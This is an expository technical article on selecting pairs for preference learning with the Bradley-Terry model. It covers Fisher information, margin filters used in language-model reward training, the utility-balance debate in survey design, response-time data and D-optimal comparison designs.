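# Which Comparisons to Collect When Learning Preferences from Paired Judgments

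## How paired judgments become a scale of value

Preference learning estimates how much people value things from the choices they make between them. In its most common form, a judge sees two items and says which is better. This is a paired judgment, or comparison, and a statistical model turns many of them into one number per item. Psychologists and statisticians have used this method since the 1920s. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews applications to orange drinks, aircraft wiring, scientific journals and tennis players. People find it easier to compare two things than to rank a long list, and a comparison can separate items that would land in the same category on a like/dislike scale. Developers of language models now use comparisons, often more than a hundred thousand of them, to teach a model which of its possible answers people prefer.

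Judgments cost money, even when the judge is another language model, so someone has to decide which pairs to ask about. Suppose a model has written four answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Answer A explains in three clear sentences that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. Answer B gives the same explanation with some padding. Answer C mentions the atmosphere but explains nothing further, and answer D blames reflection from the sea. These answers make six possible pairs, but suppose the budget covers only one judgment. Comparing A with D will almost certainly produce a correct label, but the label adds little information because nearly everyone will pick A. A and B are harder to rank, and a single judgment between them may depend as much on the judge's mood as on the text.

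Most of the training recipes described below favour pairs like A and D. Whether that is wise depends on how a judge's choices relate to value, so we need a model of the judge.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. It gives each item a value v and assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap d = v(A) − v(B):

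P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ(d). The gap d is measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds. At a gap of one logit, the odds on the better item are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

| Gap (logits) | Chance of preferring A to B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Let the four answers about the sky have values of 3, 2.8, 1 and 0. Judges then prefer A to D 95 times in 100, and A to B only 55 times in 100. The model also makes gaps add up. If judges prefer one item to a second 73% of the time, and the second to a third 73% of the time, they should prefer the first to the third 88% of the time, even if nobody ever puts that pair to them. This is what makes the result a scale and not just a ranking. It is also a strong assumption, since it gives any two pairs with the same gap the same odds, whatever the items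 are like. (The main rival, Thurstone's model of 1927, makes the same assumption with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.)

Paired comparisons identify only differences in value. Adding ten to every value changes none of the choice probabilities, so the analyst has to fix a zero point, for instance by setting one item's value to zero. Cattelan illustrates this with 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities for a semester abroad. With Stockholm set to zero, the Thurstone model estimates London at 0.98 and Paris at 0.56, which implies that a student prefers London to Paris with probability 0.66. This is consistent with the raw counts, in which 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. The comparisons don't show whether a student wants to go at all, since two students could make identical choices even if one would gladly go to any of the six universities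 and the other would rather stay at home.

For language models, the missing zero point also affects comparisons between answers to different prompts. Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so they never judge an answer about the sky against an answer about tax law. If a trained model scores one above the other, that ordering comes from how the model generalizes across prompts.

### Fitting the values

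Analysts usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. These values maximize the sum of log σ(v(winner) − v(loser)) over all judgments. If there are only two items and A wins seven of ten comparisons, the estimated gap is log(7/3), or about 0.85 logits.

With more items Zermelo's own algorithm still works. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, set it out in terms of strengths, where an item's strength is e to the power of its value. Each pass replaces every strength by

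wins of i ÷ Σ over opponents j of [comparisons between i and j ÷ (strength of i + strength of j)]

and the passes repeat until the numbers settle. At that point each item's expected number of wins equals the number it actually had. In the two-item example, starting from strengths of 1 and 1, the first pass gives 7 ÷ (10/2) = 1.4 and 3 ÷ (10/2) = 0.6, whose ratio is already 7 to 3. Larger sets can take many passes.

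According to Han and colleagues, a finite and unique solution exists only if, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. If D never wins, the likelihood keeps rising as D's value falls, so D's estimate goes to minus infinity. Cattelan mentions penalties that keep such estimates finite. This condition matters when choosing pairs, because a data set of lopsided pairs may contain hardly any upsets. The judgments then determine the order of the items but give little information about how far apart they are.

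Nobody can estimate a separate value for every answer a language model might write, so researchers treat value as a weighted sum of an answer's features. Suppose that value is twice an answer's accuracy plus its clarity. The gap in value between two answers is then twice their difference in accuracy plus their difference in clarity. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression on these feature differences. The fitted weights can also be used to estimate the value of answers that no judge has seen. In practice the features come from inside a neural network and have no names; the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 of them.

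When value is computed from features, two items can have similar values without being alike. Under the weights above, an answer that is one unit more accurate and two units less clear than another has exactly the same value. A feature's weight can be estimated only if the feature differs within pairs. If both answers in every pair had the same length, no number of judgments would show whether people like long answers.

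### Reward models and DPO

A reward model is trained on paired judgments to give each response a numerical score. Developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, as Liu and colleagues describe. For each pair, they compute the two scores and adjust the network to raise log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one), which is the Bradley-Terry likelihood again. The reward model then scores new responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a language model to produce high-scoring ones, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The size of the score differences matters as well as their order, because the algorithm weighs the scores against the penalty.

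Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, write out its loss, which in simplified notation is

score(y) = β · log( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

loss = −log σ( score(chosen) − score(rejected) )

Here p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, p_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant. A response's score measures how far training has raised its probability. With β at 0.1, the setting in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, a gap of one logit requires the chosen response to become about 22,000 times likelier relative to the rejected one. Over a response of 284 tokens (word fragments), the average length in Meta's preference data, this is an increase of less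 than 4% per token. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the method as logistic prediction of which response the judge prefers. The effects of fitting a Bradley-Terry model to selected pairs are therefore relevant to both kinds of training, although a language model has difficulties that a list of six universities does not.

### True, predicted and rated gaps

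The gap in the formulas above is the true difference in value between the two items. Nobody observes this difference, so anyone who wants to sort pairs by closeness needs a proxy for it.

The predicted gap is a model's estimate of the difference. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), for example, uses a preference-trained model to compute the DPO scores of both responses, then subtracts one from the other. The rated gap is the difference a judge reports. An annotator may call one response "slightly better", or a judge may give the two responses 8 and 6 points, in which case Pang and colleagues use the difference of 2 as the measure. Rated gaps are in the judge's own units, which can't be converted to logits at a fixed rate, and a judge who misreads a response gets both the winner and the gap wrong. Two answers can both score 8 even though most readers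 would tell them apart. A pair with a small gap, or "close pair", may therefore be close in one sense and not in another.

A margin filter discards pairs whose gap falls below a threshold. Pang and colleagues describe this as common practice, based on the intuition that such pairs are ambiguous or noisy and hinder training. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of some 61,000 pairs with ratings from language models, a threshold of one point on the rated gap would discard about half the pairs.

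### The filter in published training recipes

Meta's recipe for Llama 3 is an early example with human judges. Annotators compared responses from two different models and graded their preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta kept the top two grades and discarded pairs with similar responses, both for the reward model and for DPO. It also dropped the margin term from Llama 2's reward model loss, which had pushed scores further apart when the preference was stronger. After that change, the grade affected the reward model's training mainly by determining which pairs were kept. However, annotators sometimes edited the chosen response to improve it, and Meta trained the reward model to treat the edited version as better than the original. Edits presumably often change little, so they may have reintroduced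 some pairs with small differences.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human judgments, uses a much milder rule. Three to five people judged each pair, and the dataset kept the three judgments that agreed most. If the overall preference was zero, with some annotators leaning slightly one way and others the opposite way, the pair stayed in the published data but was left out of the reward model's training. The Bradley-Terry model predicts such split votes when the true gap is near zero, so leaving these pairs out removes evidence that the two responses are about equally good.

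Other recipes use a language model as the judge and filter pairs by its scores. *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese preference data set, discards pairs whose scores differ by less than 2.0, a threshold chosen by experiment. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes such a filter in more detail. For each prompt, the developers sampled four responses, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. They paired the best with the worst and kept the pair only if the best scored above 6 and the difference was at least 2. For safety prompts, they used a five-point scale and a minimum difference of 1. They also excluded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning to prefer a certain length. About 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger.

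In the sky example, if the judge gives answers A, B, C and D scores of 9, 9, 5 and 2, a random draw picks A or B as the chosen response, and D becomes the rejected one. A and B are never paired with each other, and C is not used.

Scores can also measure something other than value. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) likewise drew four candidates per prompt and required a score gap of at least 1.0, but its score combined the judge's scores, the language of the model's reasoning and the length of the text. The chosen response also had to contain the longer final answer. A wide gap in the combined score may therefore be partly a gap in length.

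Some developers get wide score gaps without setting a threshold. In *Apertus 1.5*, a report on two open Swiss models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe two stages of DPO. For the first, used only on the larger model, they drew responses from 24 models of very different sizes, had a judge model score them, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. In a later stage, used on both Swiss models, the model in training wrote eight or twelve answers per prompt, and the researchers again paired the best with the worst. These gaps may be narrower, since answers from one model may all be about equally good.

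*Olmo 3* (2025) also dispensed with the judge when training its reasoning model. For 200,000 prompts, it took the chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion. This is a very crude way to predict the gap in quality, because it assumes that the larger model's response is always better. On an easy prompt, both models may answer well, and the pair then gets a confident label even though the responses are almost equally good.

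When a judge model scores each response separately, it never compares the responses directly. The same two scores determine which response wins and whether the pair is kept. This method also loses the advantage Cattelan attributes to paired judgments, the ability to distinguish items that a rating scale groups together.

The selection method in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* reverses this practice and keeps the pairs whose predicted gap is below a threshold. The two policies cannot both be right for the same purpose, and choosing between them depends on two questions. The first is whether leaving pairs like A and B out of the training data gives the model wrong values or only less certain ones. The second is which selection rules keep the most information when a budget forces developers to leave out most pairs.

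## What one comparison can tell

How much a comparison reveals depends on what the analyst wants to find out. In the simplest case, the analyst already knows the values of three answers about the sky, B, C and D, and wants to place a fourth, A, on the same scale.

Let d be the gap between A and its opponent, and p the chance that A wins. After a win, the log-likelihood is log p, which rises with d at the rate 1 − p. After a loss, it is log(1 − p), which falls at the rate p. A steep slope means that the result strongly favours some values of d over others. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope:

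p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Information from independent judgments adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the variance of the estimate. The formula gives 0.25 at a tie and only 0.045 at a gap of three logits. A hundred judgments between A and B, which are 0.2 logits apart, would estimate A's value with a standard error of 0.2 logits. A hundred judgments between A and D, which are three logits apart, would leave a standard error of 0.47, and matching the precision of the comparisons with B would take about 550. A win over D does little to show whether A's value is 3 or 4, since A would win 95% of the time at 3 and 98% at 4. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, a study of how to choose pairs for reward models, liken such a comparison to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

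So when we estimate an item's position by comparing it with a known item, the comparison is more informative if the two are close. This is the usual argument for asking about close pairs, but it doesn't apply unchanged to estimating the weights of features.

### Information about feature weights

When value is a weighted sum of features, every judgment bears on the weights. Let x be the list of feature differences between the two items. The same calculation gives

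information = p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

where x xᵀ, the outer product, is a table of the products of every two feature differences. If one answer is a units more accurate and c units clearer than the other, the table has a² and c² on its diagonal and a × c in the other two places. The determinant of this table is zero, so one pair can't fix both weights, however many people judge it. It only helps to fix the particular weighted sum that separates those two answers.

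Shen and colleagues conclude from the formula that the items in a good pair should differ widely in their features, but the outcome should still be uncertain. These two aims often conflict, because a large difference in features tends to produce a large gap in value. Entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50/50, does not take the feature difference x into account.

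### Why 2.4 logits is the best gap for a single weight

Suppose there is only one feature, with weight w, and the designer can choose any difference x. The gap is u = wx, and the information about w is x²p(1 − p). If the gap is zero, the two items are identical and the analyst learns nothing from the judgment. If the gap is very large, the outcome is almost certain and the analyst again learns almost nothing, so the best gap lies between these extremes.

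Measuring the information relative to the size of the weight turns x² into u², giving u²p(1 − p). This is largest when its derivative is zero, which requires u(2p − 1) = 2, so u = 2.399. The better item then wins 91.7% of the time.

| Gap (logits) | Better item wins | Information on one item's position | Information on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
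| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.166 |

This result comes from transport research, where surveys ask people to choose between, for example, a cheap slow journey and a fast expensive one. In a 1998 conference paper, *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues derived it for surveys with several attributes. To estimate any one weight as precisely as possible, all the pairs should be at 2.4 logits. They reported that choices close to 50/50 were not desirable for efficiency, although most survey designers at the time looked for such choices because they thought difficult questions reveal the most. The number of comparisons also limits how precise the estimate can be. According to Clark and Toner (1997), in *Application of Advanced Stated Preference Design Methodology*, nine perfectly placed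 comparisons give a t-ratio (the estimate divided by its standard error) of about 2.

Nobody can place a pair at 2.4 logits without already having a good idea of the weight. Toner and colleagues advise designers who are unsure to assume weights somewhat larger than the ones they expect. The formula supports this. If the real gap is half the intended gap, the pair still gives 58% of the maximum information, but if it is twice the intended gap, the pair gives only 42%.

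### Scale and direction

With two or more features, the weights have both a scale and a direction to learn. If all the weights double, their scale changes, so every gap doubles and judges become more consistent, but the order within each pair stays the same. Direction is the rate at which one feature trades off against another, and it determines whether people prefer an answer that is more accurate but less clear. A reward model needs both because the size of its score differences matters as well as the order of the answers.

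The information in a comparison splits neatly between the two. Think of the weights as an arrow, whose length is the scale, and of the feature differences x as another arrow. Let R be the gap that the pair would have if the two arrows pointed the same way, which is the largest logit that a difference of that length can produce. The actual gap u is R times the cosine of the angle between the arrows. Lengthening the weight arrow by a small fraction changes u by u times that fraction. Turning it by a small angle, in the plane of the two arrows, changes u by √(R² − u²) times the angle. Squaring these and multiplying by p(1 − p) gives

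information on scale = u² p(1 − p)

information on direction = (R² − u²) p(1 − p)

The scale formula peaks at a gap of 2.4 logits, while the direction formula, for a given R, is largest at a tie. With R = 3, the direction formula gives 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 at a tie and 0.25 at a gap of 2.4 logits, a ninefold difference.

The rows below show such pairs for the earlier example, in which value is twice an answer's accuracy plus its clarity. Each row lists how much the first answer differs from the second.

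| Accuracy | Clarity | R | Gap | Information on scale | Information on direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.06 | −0.12 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| +0.6 | −1.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| +1.32 | −0.24 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| +1.2 | +0.6 | 3 | 3 | 0.41 | 0 |

The top row is a near-duplicate pair, and the row below it is a balanced pair. Both pairs are exact ties, so judges would split evenly on each. But the balanced pair gives a hundred times as much information about the trade-off, because its feature differences are ten times as large and the information grows with the square of those differences.

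Suppose an analyst collects a hundred judgments on the balanced pair. The range within one standard error of the true ratio of 2 is then about 1.7 to 2.4. If the analyst instead collects the hundred judgments at a gap of 2.4 logits, the range widens to about 1.3 to 3.7. Even this precision requires splitting the judgments between the pair in the table and its mirror image (+0.6, +1.2), because with a single lopsided pair the analyst can't tell a change in scale from a change in direction.

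R depends on the units of the features, so these figures are useful for comparing pairs with each other and mean little by themselves.

### What a margin filter discards

A margin filter selects pairs only by the gap between the two scores, so it discards near-duplicate pairs, which are almost worthless, along with balanced pairs, which are the best source of information about trade-offs. In the sky example, A and its padded copy B are close to being near-duplicates. A balanced pair might contain a rigorous explanation full of technical terms and a simpler one that any child could follow but that skips a step. A judge might well give both a score of 7, and a filter requiring a two-point difference would drop the pair. The model would then be trained on less evidence about how much rigour people will give up for simplicity.

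Older design theory gives the same advice about near-duplicates. Nyarko (2019), in *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions*, studies items with several two-level attributes and assumes that judges are indifferent between all of them. Then p(1 − p) is the same for every pair, and only the feature differences affect how informative a pair is. The information on each attribute's own effect is proportional to the number of attributes on which the two items differ. With eight attributes, a pair that differs on all of them gives eight times as much of this information as a pair that differs on one. But pairs that differ on about half of the attributes are better for learning how two attributes interact.

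Real judges are not indifferent, so some pairs that differ in everything will be lopsided, but these can still be useful. A pair with a gap of 2.4 logits and an R of 6 gives 2.3 units of information on direction, slightly more than the balanced pair in the table. A filter that keeps only wide gaps may thus leave a lot of evidence about trade-offs, if the remaining pairs differ a lot and their advantages don't all fall on one side. Pairing a strong model's response with a very weak model's, as the Olmo 3 developers did, seems likely to produce pairs in which one response is better in nearly every respect. No threshold can fix this, because the gap alone doesn't show how different the two responses are.

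### The dispute over utility balance

Marketing researchers have argued about close pairs since the 1990s, using the term "utility balance". Their surveys ask people to choose between products, and a question is balanced if its options have equal value to the respondent.

Traditional designs assumed that all the weights were zero. *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) showed that a researcher with reasonable guesses about the weights can do better by using those guesses to pair options that are closer in value. In one example, 11 of the 15 pairs were balanced, compared with none in the traditional design, and efficiency rose by 33%. The improved design was rightly not perfectly balanced, because if every pair were an exact tie, u would be zero throughout and the data would contain no information about scale.

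Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, looked for the best compromise. Her designs are D-optimal, which means that they minimize the joint uncertainty about all the weights, and they resemble standard designs except that one attribute serves to adjust the choice probabilities. The formulas above show where such a compromise lies. Suppose there are k features, all but one have a limited range, and the designer uses the last one, perhaps the price, to set the gap. The determinant of the information matrix is then proportional to

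u² × [p(1 − p)]^k

and it peaks where u(2p − 1) = 2/k. With one feature this is the familiar 92%. With two features the better option should win 82% of the time, with five 72%, and with ten 66%. As features are added, there are more trade-offs to learn but still only one scale, so the best pairs move towards a tie. With LLaMA's 4,096 features, the best win rate would be about 51%. That last figure is only a curiosity, since nobody can vary 4,096 internal features of a text at will, but it suggests that the 92% rule is a poor guide for reward models.

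In *Efficiency measure and utility balance*, a thread on the support forum for the survey-design software Ngene, a user asked why the balance of the program's designs varied so much. Designs for estimating willingness to pay, which is a ratio of two weights, were 98 to 99% balanced, while D-efficient designs were around 80% balanced. Someone replied that Kanninen's optimal split for two options was about 72 to 28, that her later work found the optimum varies, and that it was best to optimize for whatever matters most.

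For two options, the balance percentage defined by Scarpa and Rose (2008) in *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling* reduces to the average of 4p(1 − p). A score of 80% corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28, the same as Kanninen's reported optimum, while 98 to 99% corresponds to about 56 to 44. Pairs at 2.4 logits would score 31%. These are one user's results, but they match what the split into scale and direction predicts, because a ratio of weights depends only on direction. The user also found that the balance fell when the price weight was less certain in advance, which makes sense because a designer who doesn't know the weights can't precisely construct a tie.

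Scarpa and Rose argue that researchers who want to know willingness to pay should design their comparisons to estimate it directly, rather than to estimate each weight precisely. Toner and colleagues made the same distinction ten years earlier, warning that the best design for estimating the weights might not be the best for estimating their ratios. Much of the dispute disappears once each side states what it is trying to estimate.

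One result in the transport work seems to contradict this. Clark and Toner took a standard nine-question survey about travel cost and time and moved its pairs away from ties, to about 2.4 logits. The t-ratio for the value of time, which is itself a trade-off, rose from 3.70 to 12.86.

The differences within pairs also became much larger. In the original survey, the options differed by 15 to 40 pence and 10 to 20 minutes, and in the new one by 104 to 193 pence and 47 to 96 minutes. The formula for direction reproduces both t-ratios and shows that the whole gain came from R. Pairs near a tie with equally large differences would have given a t-ratio of about 23, but would have left the scale almost unknown. Clark and Toner note that such large differences may be impractical. When they kept the cost difference under 100 pence and the time difference to at most 50 minutes, the t-ratio was 5.68.

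Toner and colleagues also tested the method on real people. In 1996 they asked staff at the University of Leeds to choose between parking options that differed in permit price, time spent searching for a space and the walk to work. In one group, 121 people answered a standard survey, and in another, 152 answered the new one. After a correction for sample size, the new design raised the t-ratios of the three weights by 4 to 47%, and those of the two trade-offs by 33 and 55%. The gains predicted from theory were larger, at 48 to 106%.

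The weights from the new survey were only about a third as large as those from the standard one, which suggests that people answered less consistently even though the questions were supposed to be easier. With these weights, the new survey's nine pairs had gaps of 0.3 to 2.3 logits, all below the 2.4 that the design aimed for. Toner and colleagues suspected that the odd, unrounded numbers confused people, or that some options were so extreme that respondents didn't take them seriously. Either way, the theory assumes that the scale of the weights stays the same whichever pairs the designer picks, and in this case it apparently did not.

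The case for balance is weaker when people report how much they prefer one option. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, examine a popular commercial method that asks for such ratings and seeks out balanced pairs. A rating has no p(1 − p) factor, because the judge can report a large difference as easily as a small one. Balance therefore gains nothing, and perfect balance leaves the scale unknown. In their simulations, the method was 26.5% less efficient than a fixed design in which the attributes varied independently. They agree that balance can help with plain choices. They prove that, for one common measure of efficiency, the best questions become more balanced as people answer more accurately, because even a modest advantage then makes the outcome almost certain.

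### Recovering information from easy pairs

A choice between two options has only two possible answers, so it can't distinguish a large gap from a very large one. The better item wins 98% of the time when the gap is four logits and 99.97% of the time when it is eight, so a judge will almost always make the same choice in both cases. If the judge's response time were also recorded, the analyst could tell the two gaps apart, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference.

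Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. Noisy evidence accumulates, drifting towards the better item at a speed proportional to the gap, and the person decides when it reaches one of two thresholds. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that a simple version of the model reduces exactly to Bradley-Terry if the analyst ignores the times. At a gap of d logits, the average decision time is tanh(d/2) ÷ (d/2) times the average at a tie. If the thresholds are known, the choice and the time together provide information about the gap equal to a quarter of that ratio.

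| Gap (logits) | Average decision time (tie = 1) | Information from the choice | Information from choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.151 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.083 |

Response time adds no information when the two options are tied. When they differ by three logits, it more than triples the information from the comparison, and at six logits it provides nearly all of the information.

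*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applies this by coding each choice as +1 or −1 and dividing the average choice on a pair by the average decision time. Under the model, this ratio is proportional to the gap, so ordinary linear regression on the feature differences recovers the weights up to scale. The ratio stays finite even when one item wins every time, whereas choices alone would give an infinite estimate of the gap.

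The study first tested the method on artificial problems, using fifty questions in each to find the best option. As preferences grew stronger, learning from choices alone improved and then got worse, because too many of the questions had obvious answers. Favouring close pairs helped when preferences were moderately strong, but in that test the program used the true weights to pick the pairs. Adding decision times gave the best results, particularly when preferences were strong.

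The researchers then used three existing data sets of human choices and response times. They fitted the model to each participant, simulated that person's answers, and gave every method the same total time. Choices combined with response times again led to fewer errors than choices alone, but this time the method that sought out close pairs came last. The researchers attribute this to the method having to guess which pairs were close and to close pairs taking longer to judge. Under the model, the delay can't be the main reason, because a tie takes only about 1.7 times as long as a three-logit pair and its choice contains 5.5 times as much information about the gap. Bad guesses about which pairs were close probably mattered more. The goal may have mattered more too, because picking the best option requires a different kind of precision from measuring one gap.

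The answers in these tests came from the drift-diffusion model itself, so the tests show what response times could add if people behave as the model predicts. Economists have looked for results that depend less on the exact model. *Time will tell* (2018) proves that response times can replace some of the usual assumptions about the noise in people's choices. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, an analyst who has choices and response times for z against x and z against y can calculate how often people would choose x over y. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) gives an estimation method that works for the drift-diffusion model and several alternatives.

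*ResponseRank* (2025) applies the idea to reward models, using response times as a sign of how strongly a person prefers one response. Its practical value depends on clean timing data. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* warns that crowdworkers' attention varies, and a long response time could mean either a difficult choice or an interruption such as a phone call. When the texts are long, much of the time also goes into reading. When the judge is a language model, as in most of the recent training recipes, its running time depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes, so it can't be used to measure hesitation in the same way.

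## The best set of comparisons for placing items on a scale

An analyst who can collect several hundred judgments has to decide how to divide them among the pairs. Statisticians call this division a design. It gives each pair a share of the judgments, and the shares add up to one. Four items make six pairs, so their design consists of six shares, some of which may be zero.

Suppose first that each item has its own value, with no features in common. One judgment then gives p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the gap within a pair. The inverse of this number is the pair's unit variance, which for a gap of d logits works out as

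unit variance = 1 / (p(1 − p)) = 2 + e^d + e^(−d)

After N judgments on a pair, the variance of the estimated gap is about the unit variance divided by N. The unit variance is 4 at a tie, 6.7 at 1.5 logits, 22.1 at 3 logits and 92 at 4.5 logits, so measuring a wide gap directly takes many more judgments than measuring a narrow one to the same precision.

### Choosing what to minimize

Judgments used to make one value more certain cannot be used for another, so a designer needs a rule for weighing the uncertainties together. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) surveys the rules in use, most of which are named by a letter.

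| Criterion | Question | Quantity to minimize |
|---|---|---|
| D | How uncertain are all the values jointly? | Volume of the joint confidence region |
| A | How uncertain is a value on average? | Average variance of the estimates |
| G | How uncertain is the worst prediction? | Largest variance of any prediction |
| c | How uncertain is one chosen quantity, such as a single gap? | Variance of that quantity |

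Minimizing the volume in the first row is the same as maximizing the determinant of the information matrix. The D-criterion is popular partly because its best design doesn't depend on the units or on which item serves as the zero point. The A-criterion lacks this property. For example, the average variance of six universities' values generally changes when the zero point moves from Stockholm to London.

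The D-efficiency of a design is the (m − 1)th root of the ratio of its determinant to the best possible determinant, where m is the number of items. A design with a D-efficiency of one half needs twice as many judgments as the D-optimal design for the same precision. In *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians*, Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022) calculated the D-efficiency of 633 cricket matches between 13 teams in the Indian Premier League. The actual fixtures scored 78%, while a schedule in which all teams met equally often would have scored 99%. An even schedule works well here because the teams were closely matched. Based on the fitted strengths, the best team would beat the worst only about 80% of the time.

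### Comparisons as a graph

Any design forms a graph, with a point for each item and a line between every two items that judges compare. To place all the items on one scale, there must be a path along the lines between any two points. Cattelan points out that if two studies of drinks have no drink in common, nobody can tell how the drinks in one relate to those in the other. Preference data for language models don't meet this condition, because judges compare only answers to the same prompt.

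The graph also determines how precise each estimated gap is. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) explains this by treating the graph as an electrical circuit. Each line is a resistor whose resistance is the pair's unit variance divided by its number of judgments. The variance of any estimated gap is about equal to the resistance between the two items. Resistances in a row add up, so an estimate that goes through a third item contains the errors of both steps. Each extra route between two items lowers the resistance.

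In a well-connected graph, the resistance between two items depends mainly on how many comparisons each is in. If all the items have similar values, and two of them are each compared with 50 different items but not necessarily with each other, the variance of the estimated gap between those two is about 4/50 + 4/50 = 0.16, which is a standard error of 0.4 logits.

Some graphs are only weakly connected, with few comparisons between clusters of items. Osting, Brune and Osher (2012), in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, found such clusters in the 2011–12 schedule of American college football. They argue that replacing some games within conferences with games between them would make the rankings more informative. In Yahoo's film ratings, they found that adding a small number of well-chosen comparisons greatly increased the information, while adding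 the same number at random made no appreciable difference.

### A test for the best design

It would be tedious to check a design against every alternative, and a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz makes this unnecessary. For the Bradley-Terry model, a design is D-optimal if and only if every possible pair satisfies

variance of the estimated gap ÷ unit variance ≤ m − 1

The variance here assumes a budget of one judgment, divided among the pairs according to the design. In the best design, every pair that receives a share of the budget reaches the limit exactly. The left-hand side measures how much the designer would gain by moving a little of the budget to a pair. If it exceeds the limit, the pair should get more. If no pair exceeds the limit, no small change improves the design, and because the logarithm of the determinant has only one peak, no large change does either.

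By the theorem, a D-optimal design is also G-optimal, meaning that it minimizes the largest prediction variance (*Optimal experimental design and some related control problems*, 2008).

If four items have equal value and each of the six pairs gets a sixth of the budget, every estimated gap has a variance of 12 and every unit variance is 4. The ratio is 3, which equals the limit, so every pair should get the same share when the items are equal. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, add that the best shares stay almost equal when the values are close together.

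### The smallest designs are paths

Connecting m items takes at least m − 1 pairs. Kahle and colleagues proved that a D-optimal design with this minimum number of pairs is always a path, in which each item is compared with at most two others, and that it gives each pair an equal share of the comparisons. For four items, there are 20 ways to choose three pairs. Four of these leave an item out, and four are stars, which compare one central item with the other three. The remaining twelve are paths, and only they can be D-optimal.

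Their proof relies partly on computer algebra, but the Kiefer-Wolfowitz test gives a shorter argument. A design with the minimum number of pairs has only one route between any two items, and the test reduces to checking that the unit variances of the steps along that route add up to no more than the unit variance of a direct comparison.

A star can't meet this condition. At least two of the three items around the centre must be both better or both worse than it. The gap between those two is no larger than the wider of their gaps to the centre, so comparing them directly has a lower unit variance than the two steps through the centre together, which violates the condition. The same argument excludes any design with a branch and shows that an optimal path must run in order from the worst item to the best.

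### Four equally spaced items

Whether a path is the best of all designs depends on how far apart the items are. Put four items in a row, with s logits between neighbours. For items two steps apart, the condition is

2 × (2 + e^s + e^(−s)) ≤ 2 + e^(2s) + e^(−2s)

If we write t for e^s + e^(−s), this becomes t² − 2t − 4 ≥ 0, so t must be at least 1 + √5, or 3.24. t reaches this value at s = 1.06, where the better of two neighbours wins 74% of the time. The condition for the two end items holds easily at this spacing, because the unit variances of the three steps add up to 15.7, while the direct comparison has a unit variance of 26.2. The best design therefore compares only neighbours when the spacing is at least 1.06 logits. The threshold is the same for a longer row of equally spaced items.

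The best shares change gradually as the spacing grows:

| Spacing (logits) | Each outer pair of neighbours | Middle pair of neighbours | Each pair two steps apart | The two ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 22.6% | 15.8% | 16.9% | 5.2% |
| 0.8 | 27.0% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 0 |
| 1.06 or more | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |

The widest pair is the first to go, at a spacing of about 0.57 logits.

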